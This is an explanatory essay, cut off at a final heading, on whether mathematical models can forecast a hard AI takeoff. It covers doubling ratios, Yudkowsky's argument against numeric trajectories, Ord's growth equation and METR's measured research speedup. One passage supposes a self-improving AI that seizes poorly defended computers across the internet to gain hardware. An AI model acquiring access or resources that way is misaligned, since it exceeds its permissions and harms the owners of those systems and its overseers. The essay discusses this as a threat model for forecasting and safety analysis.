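# Can quantitative models predict the course of a hard takeoff?

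## What is a hard takeoff, and what would count as predicting one?

A hard takeoff is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, too fast for people to respond while it happens. The usual reason for expecting such speed is that AI would by then be doing AI research, so each improvement would help produce the next. People have argued about the idea since the 1960s, and one long-running dispute is whether anyone could forecast a takeoff's course in numbers, such as how capable AI would be in a given month or how many months it would take to get from one level of ability to another.

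The idea goes back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good wrote *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

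### Takeoff, recursion and the doubling ratio

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level, whatever its speed. In a 2014 book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a set of reading-group notes on that book, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

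"Hard" and "soft" track something slightly different. A takeoff is hard if it outruns people's ability to respond and soft if it leaves them time, which means that the answer depends partly on the people. A government with inspectors inside the AI companies and the legal power to halt a training run might cope with a one-year takeoff that would overwhelm a government with neither. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give a feel for the problem by squeezing the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. In their version the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Technology has sped up tenfold in this story while human brains and institutions still run at their old pace. (They are describing technological progress in general, and a hard takeoff in AI could be a good deal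 quicker than that.)

A hard takeoff doesn't have to involve a sudden break in the growth curve. The AI researcher Paul Christiano's "slow takeoff" is a smooth curve that steepens until growth becomes extremely fast. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk whose 2008 argument set off much of the debate, calls a hard takeoff "FOOM".

Recursion here means the loop in which better AI does better AI research, which produces better AI. Suppose a company's researchers spend much of the week writing and fixing code for their experiments, and they train a model that writes this code well. They can now run more experiments each month, find more improvements and finish the next model sooner. That model writes even better code and perhaps starts to suggest which experiments to run, which speeds up work on the model after that.

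Such a loop doesn't have to accelerate, as *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) explains. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further doubling of capability takes more research than the one before. The loop also increases the amount of research being done, and progress speeds up only if that amount grows faster than the amount each doubling requires.

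The doubling ratio measures the outcome of that contest. It is the time that one doubling of AI capability or research speed takes, divided by the time that the previous doubling took. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the research group AI Futures Project, calls it *b*. If the ratio is below 1, each doubling is shorter than the last and progress accelerates. If it is exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long, which is ordinary exponential growth, like compound interest at a fixed rate. If it is above 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and progress continues but slows. The table applies this to a process whose first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold increase.

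| Doubling ratio | First three doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12, 9.6 and 7.7 months | about 4½ years |
| 1 | 12, 12 and 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.25 | 12, 15 and 18.8 months | about 33 years |

A ratio below 1 does not by itself make a takeoff hard. With a ratio of 0.8 and a first doubling of ten years, a thousandfold increase takes about 45 years, which gives people plenty of time to respond. The same increase takes about 33 weeks if the ratio is 1.25 and the first doubling takes one week, and people might not have time to respond. The starting speed therefore matters too, as does the ceiling, since a process that stops after two doublings has only quadrupled, whatever its ratio. Davidson and colleagues accordingly treat the initial speed-up, the acceleration, the peak growth rate and the final plateau as separate questions. The ratio still matters a lot in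 practice. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, fast takeoffs usually needed each doubling to take less time than the last.

The table also holds the ratio constant, but real ratios vary. Davidson and colleagues use human population growth as an example. Going from about 200 million people to 400 million took some 1,100 years, and the following doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. The ratios are about 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. All are below 1, so anyone who forecast that the next doubling would be quicker would have been right each time. The size of the speedup was harder to forecast. Someone in 1900 who expected the most recent ratio to hold would have predicted the next doubling within 30 years, but it took 60. Davidson and colleagues also expect any period of accelerating growth to be one part of an S-curve, which flattens as the process nears some physical limit.

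### Five things a forecaster might predict

The population case already contains two different forecasts, one of direction and one of rate, with very different records. For a takeoff it helps to split the matter further. A forecaster might be trying to predict any of these:

- The capability of AI at a given date. How much faster will AI be making a leading company's research go in June 2028? Anyone who could answer this for every date would have the trajectory, the full curve of capability against time.
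- The date on which AI crosses a threshold. The AI Futures Project uses several, including the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading developer's whole coding staff, and the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that can fully automate AI research and make human researchers unnecessary.
- The duration from one threshold to another, such as the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence.
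- The general shape of the curve: whether it accelerates, holds steady or fizzles out, and whether it is smooth or jumpy.
- The probability that the takeoff will be fast.

The trajectory is the most demanding of these to predict, because a correct trajectory would also give the dates, the durations and the shape. Getting one of those right doesn't guarantee getting the others right. Suppose a forecaster predicts the Automated Coder for January 2028 and superintelligence for January 2030, but they arrive in January 2031 and January 2033. Both predicted dates are three years too early, but the predicted duration of two years is correct. A chip shortage in 2027 that ended before the takeoff began could cause this. A forecast could also get the first date right and the time from there to superintelligence badly wrong.

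Good was wrong about the date of the first ultraintelligent machine, because the twentieth century ended without one. His claim about the kind of process such a machine would set off did not depend on the date, and it remains untested.

Some model-builders claim less for their models on takeoff than on dates. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The model treats software engineering and research taste (skill at choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results) as a single ability. For that reason, the researcher behind it offers it as a forecast of when AI will reach milestones such as the Superhuman AI Researcher, and makes no claim about how long the further step to superintelligence would take. The AI Futures Project does model that step, with a separate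 phase in which AI's research taste keeps improving. But Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's builders, says he trusts it less for the speed of takeoff than for dates, and doesn't trust it all that much for dates either.

The length of a takeoff also depends on where the forecaster puts the start and the finish. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), Tom Davidson mainly measures takeoff from the point where AI can do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to the point where it can do all of them. If training an AI that can do all of them needs far less computing power than his median guess, he gives the transition about a 40% chance of taking less than a year and about a 90% chance of taking less than ten. He separately guesses that going from human-level AI to superintelligence would take less than a year, unless humanity chose to go slower. People casually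 call both of these "takeoff speed", so two people who quote different ones can seem to disagree when they don't.

A forecast of a takeoff's shape doesn't need numbers. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, sketches three outcomes. In an intelligence "fizzle", the returns on self-improvement shrink so fast that it soon stops mattering. In a "combustion", AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy until output takes between a month and a year to double, and people have some chance to react. In an "explosion", which is the hard takeoff, an AI reinvests its gains in itself on short timescales and pulls far ahead. He gives no date for any of them and lists "when" among the things that people would like to know but probably can't, but he has some hope of working out which of the three to expect.

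Probabilities are the hardest kind of forecast to mark right or wrong. Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, ran the group's model with his own settings and got a 26% chance of going from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year. He raised this to 30% to allow for things the model leaves out, such as the automation of chip production. Whether the step takes eight months or eight years, the outcome won't show that 30% was wrong. We can check a weather forecaster by counting how many of the days given a 30% chance of rain were wet. But there will be at most one first takeoff, so anyone judging the 30% has to judge the reasoning and inputs behind it, or the forecaster's record on other questions.

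### The dispute, and why every test of it is indirect

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that no mathematics would quantitatively predict the trajectory of a hard takeoff, because insights, bottlenecks and windfalls of resources would break up any smooth curve and recursion would magnify even small irregularities. He therefore made only qualitative forecasts, which give a direction, order, bound or kind of outcome but no date or rate. Davidson, the AI Futures Project and others have since built numerical models, though they are not especially confident in them. The AI Futures Project warns that its model omits some factors and that many of its parameter values are intuitive guesses. It argues that anyone with a view about takeoff is already weighing these considerations somehow, and that equations let other people inspect the weighing and correct it as data come in. Both sides agree that the numbers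 are shaky, but they disagree about whether such numbers can add information about a takeoff that a purely qualitative forecast lacks.

Taken strictly, the 2008 claim covers only the trajectory. It does not rule out estimating a duration to within a factor of ten or putting a sensible probability on a fast outcome, and Yudkowsky himself was willing to predict the shape.

No hard takeoff has happened, so forecasts can't be checked against one. The closest thing to direct evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studies how much AI is speeding up research at the company that makes the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have climbed nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The best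 estimate of the speedup is 1.9 times, and the 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and found that human researchers still control the process. Outsiders have limited ability to check these findings because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

So part of the loop is running, though how much is debatable. *Iron Makes Iron* (Ball, 2026) separates weak recursion, in which a technology is a key input to making better versions of itself, from strong recursion, in which it plans and builds its successor on its own. Weak recursion is ordinary. Smiths used iron tools to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. As far as anyone knows, strong recursion has never occurred. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and writes in a personal capacity, sees ample evidence of weak recursion in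 METR's findings and almost none of strong recursion. The distinction seems right, though there is no sharp line between the two, and METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. In November 2026 forecasters were still arguing about when AI would take over the research entirely. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed with the AI Futures Project and put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

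METR's figure also doesn't give a doubling ratio. Calculating one requires the lengths of two consecutive doublings, and the 1.9 is a single near-doubling in the pace of improvement. The figure is compatible with the pace doubling again in six months or in three years, which would point to very different futures.

Researchers can still test parts of the models. They can check whether the models got earlier milestones right, measure inputs such as how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and look at how other self-reinforcing processes have behaved. A model that passes one of these tests won't necessarily pass the others. Correctly predicting the year the Automated Coder arrives would show some skill with dates, but the time from there to superintelligence depends largely on how fast AI's research taste improves, according to the AI Futures Project. The arrival date is some evidence of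 takeoff speed, because early arrivals tend to go with fast takeoffs in the group's model. Counting gains in research taste alone, the doubling ratio is below about 0.7 in 17% of all the simulations, but in 35% of those in which a superhuman coder (a milestone close to the Automated Coder) arrives in 2027. Most of the early arrivals still have a higher ratio, and Kokotajlo is not sure that the link between early arrival and fast takeoff is correct.

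## Why did Yudkowsky hold that no mathematics would predict the trajectory?

Yudkowsky made the claim at the end of "Hard Takeoff", a blog post of 2 December 2008. It was part of a long exchange with Robin Hanson, an economist who thought that past economic growth was a better guide to AI than new theories about intelligence. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the whole exchange. Hanson pointed out that growth had become much faster after each of a few transitions, such as the arrival of farming and of industry. Extending the series, he expected the economy to have a doubling time of a week to a month after the next transition.

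Yudkowsky offered no numerical forecast of his own. When Hanson suggested checking his theory against historical growth rates, he was surprised, because it had never occurred to him that the theory ought to produce numbers. When he was younger, he had used Moore's Law (the steady doubling of transistors on a chip) to estimate when computers would match the brain, but he later thought this was silly. He admits that he thought of some of his reasons for avoiding numbers afterwards. He argued, roughly, that engineers can calculate the path of a moon rocket because they understand each part precisely, and managers can guess how long a project will take by looking at similar projects. A self-improving AI fits neither case, so the best anyone can do is think through the causes and draw loose conclusions where the support strongly favors one side. He felt able to say that progress should speed up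 at some point, but not that the doubling time would halve.

That is a general argument for modesty about new things, but "Hard Takeoff" and the posts leading up to it contain a more specific one about feedback and jumps.

### A loop that past growth lacked

Suppose a bond pays $10 a year and its owner spends the interest. The total interest received grows in a straight line, *y = mt*, and reaches $30 after three years. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest instead, the growth rate depends on how much the owner already has, so *dy/dt = my*. The solution is the exponential curve *y = e^(mt)*.

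Yudkowsky thinks recursion will change how AI progresses. Past growth had no such loop. Natural selection built human brains, which then built up science and technology, but nobody used the science to redesign the brain. He doubts that anyone could describe a real self-improving AI by solving equations. The real process would be a choppy chain of several equations, with the output of the last feeding into the first.

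His example of a loop that runs down is an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to its own code. The first pass makes it 20% faster, so it gets more optimising done in the same time, and the second pass brings the total gain to 24%. The third brings it to 24.8%, and the total levels off at 25%. Each pass adds a fifth as much as the one before. If we call that fraction *k*, the total gain is the first gain divided by (1 − *k*), which here is 20% divided by 0.8.

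The total becomes very sensitive to *k* as *k* approaches 1. With the same first gain, a *k* of 0.98 gives a total of 1,000% and a *k* of 0.99 gives 2,000%. At 1 or above, the total has no limit. A forecaster whose estimate of *k* was off by 0.01 could therefore get the total wrong by a factor of two, or predict a limit where there is none.

Yudkowsky's main example in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of further fissions caused by the neutrons from one fission. When *k* is 0.9994, one fission leads to about 1,670 in all before the chain dies out. At 1.0006, the value the reactor reached, the physics of a single fission was the same, but the reaction doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut it down.

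### Where the jumps would come from

If improvements arrived in a steady stream, a forecaster might still measure *k* and extrapolate. Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect something rougher.

He draws the first from the gap between humans and chimpanzees. The two species share about 95% of their DNA by his figure, and their brains have broadly similar anatomy, yet only humans build rockets. This might mean that general intelligence has a threshold, so that a few last adjustments turn a mediocre mind into a very powerful one. He calls this only a light suggestion. The lineages separated millions of years ago, which left time for many adaptations, each making the next possible. The crucial change might also have been in motivation, such as greater curiosity, in which case AI developers would not necessarily see a similar jump. Evolution may also be a poor guide to engineering. The comparison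 shows little more than that a modest difference in design can produce a large difference in results.

Yudkowsky's example of a resource windfall is an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make just the improvements it has already thought of. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents a bigger cloud. He supposes that it uses the new hardware badly, so that 10,000 times the computing power makes it improve itself only ten times as fast. The fifty years of work would still shrink to five.

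A second effect matters more for the argument. Every later improvement now applies to 10,000 times as much hardware, so it does more good and is more likely to lead to another improvement. Yudkowsky later compared this to a business deciding whether to pay $1 million for an invention that makes all its processes 1% better, which is a terrible investment for a company worth $10 million but a great one for a company worth $1 billion. Similarly, extra hardware could raise *k* from just below 1 to just above it and turn a slow process into a fast one, even though the AI has had no new idea about how to think.

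The same kind of windfall could come from hardware that an AI already has, which people call a hardware overhang. In 2008 an ordinary processor performed about two billion steps a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second. Yudkowsky suspected that the brain's enormous parallelism mostly makes up for this slowness, and that a well-designed program could think faster than a person on a mid-sized cluster of computers. If so, progress in AI theory would suddenly put unused speed to work. His guess has held up only partly. Developers have since got most of their large gains while using far more hardware than a mid-sized cluster, although a better algorithm could still make existing chips much more productive.

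The last source is insight, meaning knowledge that makes many problems easier to solve. His standard example is calculus. Insights can lead to further insights, but nobody can repeat Newton's steps to get a second calculus that is twice as powerful. He expects the largest discontinuity when an AI can do AI theory as human researchers do and can, for example, rewrite the field's standard textbook as well as its own source code. Such an AI could redesign the principles it runs on, and he thinks the real "FOOM" would begin there. He guesses that this ability would appear at about the same time as roughly human-level general ability, but says that he doesn't trust the guess and has nothing better to go on.

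### From rough growth to unpredictable growth

He concludes that people can make up models if they like, but that reality will include "discrete jumps, bottlenecks, bonanzas, insights", and that recursion will "amplify even small roughnesses in the trajectory". Set out in steps, the argument looks like this:

1. Some improvements to an AI are worth far more than others, because they cross a threshold or supply an insight. (Empirical.)
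2. Bottlenecks separate them, and during a bottleneck most attempts at improvement achieve little. (Empirical.)
3. An AI can gain a great deal of usable computing power in a short time. (Empirical.)
4. Once AI does AI research, its ability largely determines how fast its ability improves. (Empirical.)
5. In a process that sets its own pace, a small irregularity early on can make a large difference later. (Mathematics of feedback.)
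6. Therefore no mathematical model will predict the trajectory of a hard takeoff quantitatively.

Only the fifth premise is mathematical, and it is about what can happen. Whether it does happen depends on which equation describes AI research, which is again an empirical question.

The first five steps also don't quite establish the sixth. Someone with a good enough theory can predict even a jumpy, sensitive process. Fermi correctly calculated beforehand that the reactor would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers. A commenter on *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* argued at the time that Fermi had a powerful model and trusted its precise prediction, and that this looks more like Hanson's approach than Yudkowsky's.

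The argument therefore also needs the premise that nobody can work out in advance where the irregularities will fall or how big they will be. "Hard Takeoff" doesn't state this premise, but the earlier posts offer some support for it. Fermi could calculate *k* because every fission is much like every other, whereas discoveries are all different, and there is no common unit for counting how many of them it takes to produce the next. Yudkowsky thinks it is also very difficult to predict cascades, in which one development happens to open the way to another. In his example, farming made trade regular, regular trade created debts to record, and the need to record them led to writing.

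He adds a consideration he calls "magic", which is that a mind smarter than the forecaster will look for shortcuts the forecaster hasn't thought of. Similarly, Victorians who imagined the future thought of giant engines and flying machines but not of nanotechnology. This is a decent reason to expect surprises, but a weaker reason to give up on forecasting the early part of a takeoff, when AI is still close to human level and its research still resembles what people do.

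### A view that came before the argument

Yudkowsky held most of this view ten years before "Hard Takeoff". In *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, a mailing-list message arguing with Hanson, Yudkowsky (1998) described the path of a self-improving AI as "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks". He reasoned that each gain in intelligence either produces enough extra efficiency to sustain the process or doesn't, so progress is either easy or very hard. He added that even smooth functions turn sharp when they have positive feedback.

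Yudkowsky relied more on intuition in the 1998 message than in the later posts. Hanson had asked where his conclusions came from, if not from comparison with other kinds of growth. Yudkowsky replied, in effect, that he had designed the thing and was reporting how he thought it would work. He also cited the history of AI, which he saw as a few big wins, including early neural networks, among many failures. That is better evidence of uneven progress, but he chose the few examples himself, and people tend to remember breakthroughs and forget the small improvements around them.

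Yudkowsky allowed in the message that slow, steady improvement could happen when people intervene or add computing power. In the 2008 exchange he also accepted that researchers might improve an AI fairly smoothly, even up to average human ability, though he thought this less likely and said it would count against him to some degree. But he held that smooth progress couldn't continue well beyond the smartest humans. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic in October 2026 happened while human researchers were still in control, so whether it was smooth or rough only weakly tests a claim about what happens after AI takes over the research.

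### Mathematics that rules things out

During the debate, Hanson complained that it is far too easy to invent new abstractions, and that people should test them on familiar cases before applying them to distant ones. This complaint applied to terms such as "insight" and "cascade", which nobody had measured. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, partly answers it.

The paper proposes that everyone with a view on takeoff write it down as a set of return-on-investment curves, which show how much thinking ability improves with a given investment in, say, computing power or research. Each person would also specify which past observations would rule out which curves. The next stage is to put the rival views into a common format so that people can compare their assumptions. The most ambitious stage is to start with a wide range of possible curves, give more weight to the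 simple ones, update the weights using historical evidence, and sample from the curves that remain.

Yudkowsky uses human evolution to argue against the view that a takeoff will fizzle because each further step in intelligence always needs exponentially more hardware. Our ancestors became far more capable over about five million years without anything like a hundredfold increase in brain size, so he rejects any curve that would have required one. This rules out one view of takeoff but doesn't predict when one would happen. The evidence is also indirect, because engineers and natural selection work in such different ways, and he says himself that the difficulty curves for evolution and AI engineering almost certainly differ.

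In a second example, Yudkowsky accepts the direction of a calculation's result but rejects its numbers. Suppose that human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and then become programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes 18 months, the next takes 9 and the one after that takes 4½. If each doubling keeps taking half as long as the last, the speed reaches infinity after 36 months. Nobody should believe that figure, which falls to about 26 months if the researchers switch to faster chips continuously instead of waiting for each doubling to finish. But in both versions progress is far faster than the old rate of one doubling every 18 months, and Yudkowsky thinks it reasonable to believe that it would be.

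On the narrow claim about the trajectory, Yudkowsky has not retreated from his 2008 position. He still says that we shouldn't expect to predict how many neutrons the metaphorical reactor will emit after two minutes. He expects that even the full version of his programme would yield only a few yes-or-no answers, and no narrow estimates of how the process will run.

Yudkowsky did make some concessions, though. In 2008 he argued that an AI's development would not be smooth, but in 2013 he listed whether early growth will be smooth or "jerky" among the questions that research might plausibly answer. He also criticised people who declare everything unknowable, because many historical processes turned out to be fairly regular and such people may be passing up predictions they could have made. He accepted that "I don't know" has to correspond to some probability distribution, even if a very wide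 one. His median date for an intelligence explosion differed by 45 years from that of Carl Shulman, another participant in the debate, and he thought this difference too large to ignore.

This last concession makes a quantitative forecast of the trajectory possible, though the paper doesn't say so. Someone who can sample from a weighted set of growth curves can estimate a probability for any feature of a takeoff, including how far it will have gone after six months, though the spread might be enormous. Yudkowsky's position by 2013 is better described as a prediction that models that accurately reflect our uncertainty will give very wide ranges. That is a claim about how much we know, so more data could change it.

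### Three conditions for the conclusion

The 2008 argument works only if the irregularities are large compared with ordinary progress. Suppose the number of useful improvements in a year varies at random around 1,000, all of similar size. The yearly total will then typically be within about 3% of the average, and a forecaster can ignore the individual surprises. If progress instead depends on about four big breakthroughs a year, the typical variation is 50%. Yudkowsky thought a few big insights would matter most, while Hanson expected many small ones.

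The argument also requires that no one can put useful probabilities on the irregularities. An insurer can predict the total bill for house fires fairly well without knowing which houses will burn down this year. There is no comparable record of past AI takeoffs, so any probability would rest heavily on judgement. People can still offer one, as Hanson did when he put the chance that his own historical series would fail to continue at between a quarter and a half. This premise is probably the argument's weakest point, given what Yudkowsky accepted in 2013. Its best defence is that such probabilities might be so spread out that they add nothing to a qualitative forecast.

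Finally, the argument requires recursion to magnify the irregularities, so that a small early difference keeps growing until forecasts that began close together end up far apart. If a jump only brought every later milestone forward by three months, forecasters could correct for it once they had seen it. Some feedback processes amplify disturbances and others damp them, so the presence of a loop in AI research isn't enough to show that the irregularities would grow.

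## Does recursion turn small errors into large ones?

Recursion can turn small errors into large ones, depending on the kind of error and on whether someone is forecasting a level or a date. Yudkowsky's bond example illustrates this. *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), another post from his exchange with Hanson, gives the example more realistic numbers. An investor has $100,000 in bonds that pay 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest, so the holding grows by 4% a year. For comparison, suppose a second investor has the same bonds but keeps that 80% as cash, which adds $4,000 a year. Suppose also that each gets an extra $10,000 at the start that a forecaster doesn't know about, and that the first investor puts it into bonds while the second keeps it as cash.

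After 50 years the second investor is still $10,000 richer than forecast, while the first is about $71,000 richer, so reinvestment has multiplied the forecaster's error in dollars by seven. But it hasn't made the error in dates any worse. The first investor reaches $200,000, $500,000 and $1 million about 2.4 years earlier than forecast, and the second investor is 2.5 years early.

AI progress might do more than compound, though, and in that case some errors grow much faster.

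### The growth equation

One equation covers both investors as well as faster kinds of growth:

*dS/dt = cS^p*

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord treats *dS/dt* = *cSᵖ* as the standard form for models of AI improving AI. Here *S* is AI capability, *dS/dt* is how fast it is rising, *c* sets the overall pace, and the exponent *p* determines how strongly capability affects the rate of progress.

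If *p* is 1, doubling AI's capability doubles the rate of progress, so growth is exponential, as with the reinvested bonds. If *p* is above 1, doubling capability more than doubles the rate, and growth is faster than exponential. If *p* is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. If *p* is 0, capability has no effect on the rate, as with the investor who keeps the interest as cash.

The exponent *p* also determines the doubling ratio, *b*. Each doubling requires twice the gain in capability of the one before, and progress at each stage is 2^p times as fast as at the same stage of the previous doubling. Each doubling therefore takes 2/2^p times as long as the last, so *b = 2^(1−p)*. The ratio is 0.71 for an exponent of 1.5, 1 for an exponent of 1, and 1.41 for an exponent of 0.5.

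Knowing that a process is recursive isn't enough to tell which of these cases applies. In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky described the step from spending interest to reinvesting it as a change from *y = F(t)* to *dy/dt = F(y)*. He said that with sublinear returns the recursive version would be slower than the original, but that isn't always true. If *F* is the square root, the original is *y = √t* and the recursive version is *y = t²/4*, which starts more slowly but overtakes the original after about two and a half units of time. Recursion makes this process grow much faster in the long run, but because *F* has an exponent of 0.5, each doubling still takes 1.41 times as long as the one before.

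Ord shows that *p = 1 + λ − β* when the improvement is in software and the stock of chips is fixed. Here λ measures how much extra research labour helps, and is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Whether growth accelerates therefore depends on the difference between λ and β, which are both hard to measure. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, *p* is 1.1 and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. If β is really 0.7, *p* is 0.9 and each doubling takes about 7% longer.

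### A jump in capability

Suppose AI capability would take 12 months to double, but a lucky insight raises it by 10% at the start. A forecaster knows the equation exactly and misses only the insight. The table shows how far capability then exceeds the forecast.

| Doubling ratio | Lead at the start | After two years | After three years | How early AI reaches each later threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
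| 0.7 | 10% | 28% | about 250% | 1.9 months |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1.7 months |
| 1.2 | 10% | 7% | 6% | 1.5 months |

The lead over the forecast grows only in the first row, where the exponent is above 1 and more capable AI improves at a higher percentage rate. With an exponent of 1, the percentage rate is the same at every level of capability, so the lead stays at 10%. With an exponent below 1, more capable AI improves at a lower percentage rate, so the lead shrinks.

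At a ratio of 0.7, a 10% surprise leaves AI about three and a half times as capable as forecast after three years, which is the sort of amplification Yudkowsky had in mind. But AI reaches each threshold only 1.9 months early. Both figures are correct because, by the end of the third year, capability is forecast to double in little more than a month, so 1.9 months allows nearly two doublings.

Ord calculates the time needed to reach a given level by adding up the time that each small gain along the way takes. A jump skips some of those gains, but the rest take as long as they would have anyway, because in this equation the rate of progress depends only on current capability. The error in the dates therefore stays fixed, and the jump doesn't change the time between two later thresholds, such as the Automated Coder and superintelligence.

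How much time a jump saves depends on when it happens. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, a free doubling at the start saves 12 months. After five doublings, it saves only about 2 months, because AI would soon have made the same gain anyway. Those two months could still matter a great deal to people trying to respond, since only 5.6 months remain until the tenth doubling. If each doubling instead takes 1.2 times as long as the one before, a free doubling after the first five saves about 30 months. If a forecaster misses several jumps, the savings add together instead of multiplying, and in an accelerating process the late ones add little.

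All of this assumes that the jump doesn't change the equation itself, but Yudkowsky's windfall of hardware does. In Ord's version of the equation, more chips permanently raise *c*, which shortens all later doublings by the same percentage. If λ is 0.5, for example, doubling the chips shortens each remaining doubling by 29%. The error in the dates then grows only in proportion to the length of the forecast. An insight that made later insights easier to find could change *p*, which would be a bigger problem.

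### An error in the exponent

The next table again starts with a doubling that takes 12 months. This time there are no jumps, and only the ratio differs.

| Doubling ratio | Exponent | Second doubling | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.51 | 8.4 months | 39 months |
| 0.9 | 1.15 | 10.8 months | 78 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 12 months | 120 months |
| 1.1 | 0.86 | 13.2 months | 191 months |
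| 1.2 | 0.74 | 14.4 months | 312 months |

If the first doubling takes a year, raising the ratio of each doubling's length to the previous one's from 0.9 to 1.1 lengthens the second doubling by less than two and a half months. Someone who has watched only two doublings has only that difference to tell the two ratios apart. Over ten doublings, the same change adds more than nine years to the total time.

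Measurement error makes this worse. Suppose researchers time two consecutive doublings at 12 months each, but each figure could be wrong by 10% in either direction. If the doublings really took 13.2 and 10.8 months, the ratio is 0.82 and all ten doublings take a little over five years. If they took 10.8 and 13.2 months, the ratio is 1.22 and ten doublings take 26 years. Measurements of AI capability aren't obviously more accurate, since even the choice of unit is debatable.

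More doublings would give a better estimate, but in an accelerating process the first few take up most of the time. At a ratio of 0.7, the first three of ten doublings take 26 of the 39 months. A forecaster who waits for them has two ratios to work with and about 13 months left, in which capability will double another seven times. At a ratio of 1.2, the first three take 44 of the 312 months, which leaves plenty of time to use the estimate. So this method of forecasting works better when growth is slowing, although people need it more when growth is accelerating.

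A good estimate can also go out of date. Suppose the ratio is 0.7 for five doublings and then rises to 1.1, perhaps because ideas become harder to find. The last five doublings then take about 19 months instead of 5.6. This changes the intervals between thresholds as well as the dates, so forecasters can't correct for it by shifting every date by the same amount, as they could after a jump.

Under the simple equation, Yudkowsky's premise about amplification is therefore right for errors in the exponent and, if *p* is above 1, for the effect of a jump on capability at a fixed date. It is wrong for the effect of a single jump on the dates of later thresholds. A real takeoff could differ from the equation in several ways.

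### What the equation leaves out

In the equation, a gain in capability speeds up progress immediately, but in practice someone has to design, train and start using the better AI first. Ord compares this delay to the one in a microphone that picks up sound from its own speaker 30 metres away. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart. He calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time. In AI, it could be seconds for redesigning the software tools around a model, months for improving pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training), or decades for inventing a new way to make chips.

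Ord thinks it very unlikely that the generation time can get arbitrarily close to zero. If it reaches a minimum while each generation still adds the same percentage, growth becomes exponential, though possibly very fast. The doubling ratio then rises to 1, and a growing lead stops growing. Delays could therefore limit how much a jump is amplified, even if the ratio starts well below 1.

The equation also treats capability as a single number. Suppose an insight makes AI far better at writing code, but experiments take as long as before. AI would then spend much of its time waiting for results, and the insight would save less time than the equation implies. More generally, a smooth equation in which one quantity's rate of change depends only on that quantity can't be chaotic in the way weather is, but equations for three or more interacting quantities can be. This doesn't show that AI research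 is chaotic, but the reassuring result about jumps might not hold in a model with separate terms for software, chips, data and experiments.

Limits make forecasting easier, at least for capability. If AI eventually reaches a ceiling, it ends up at the same level whether or not it made an early jump, and the error in the forecast level disappears. But the forecaster would need to know where the ceiling is. Ord lists several candidates, including the training data available, the limits of silicon chips and the limits of neural networks, and notes that an explosion might stall before reaching any of them.

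The exponent might also change as AI gets more capable. Ord gives the example of an AI whose monthly growth rate is 10%, then 20%, then 30%, and so on. On a smooth version of this curve, the third doubling takes 0.77 times as long as the second. A forecaster who expected that ratio to hold would predict infinite capability about four months after the third doubling. But the ratio rises towards 1, so capability keeps growing without ever becoming infinite. At the predicted time, it is about 200 times its starting level.

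Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, though he counts an exponent above 1 as some evidence for one. He also finds that small random variations in the rate of progress don't usually change the type of growth, as long as progress never stops altogether. This suggests that some roughness wouldn't ruin a forecast. But near the borderlines between types of growth, the outcome is "exquisitely sensitive" to small differences, and the available measurements are rough.

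Even a perfect measurement of the exponent would depend on the unit used for progress. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. The same progress is exponential when expressed as the odds of beating an opponent of fixed strength. Both descriptions are correct, so a claim that progress is accelerating is incomplete unless it specifies the unit.

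### Why the equation reaches infinity

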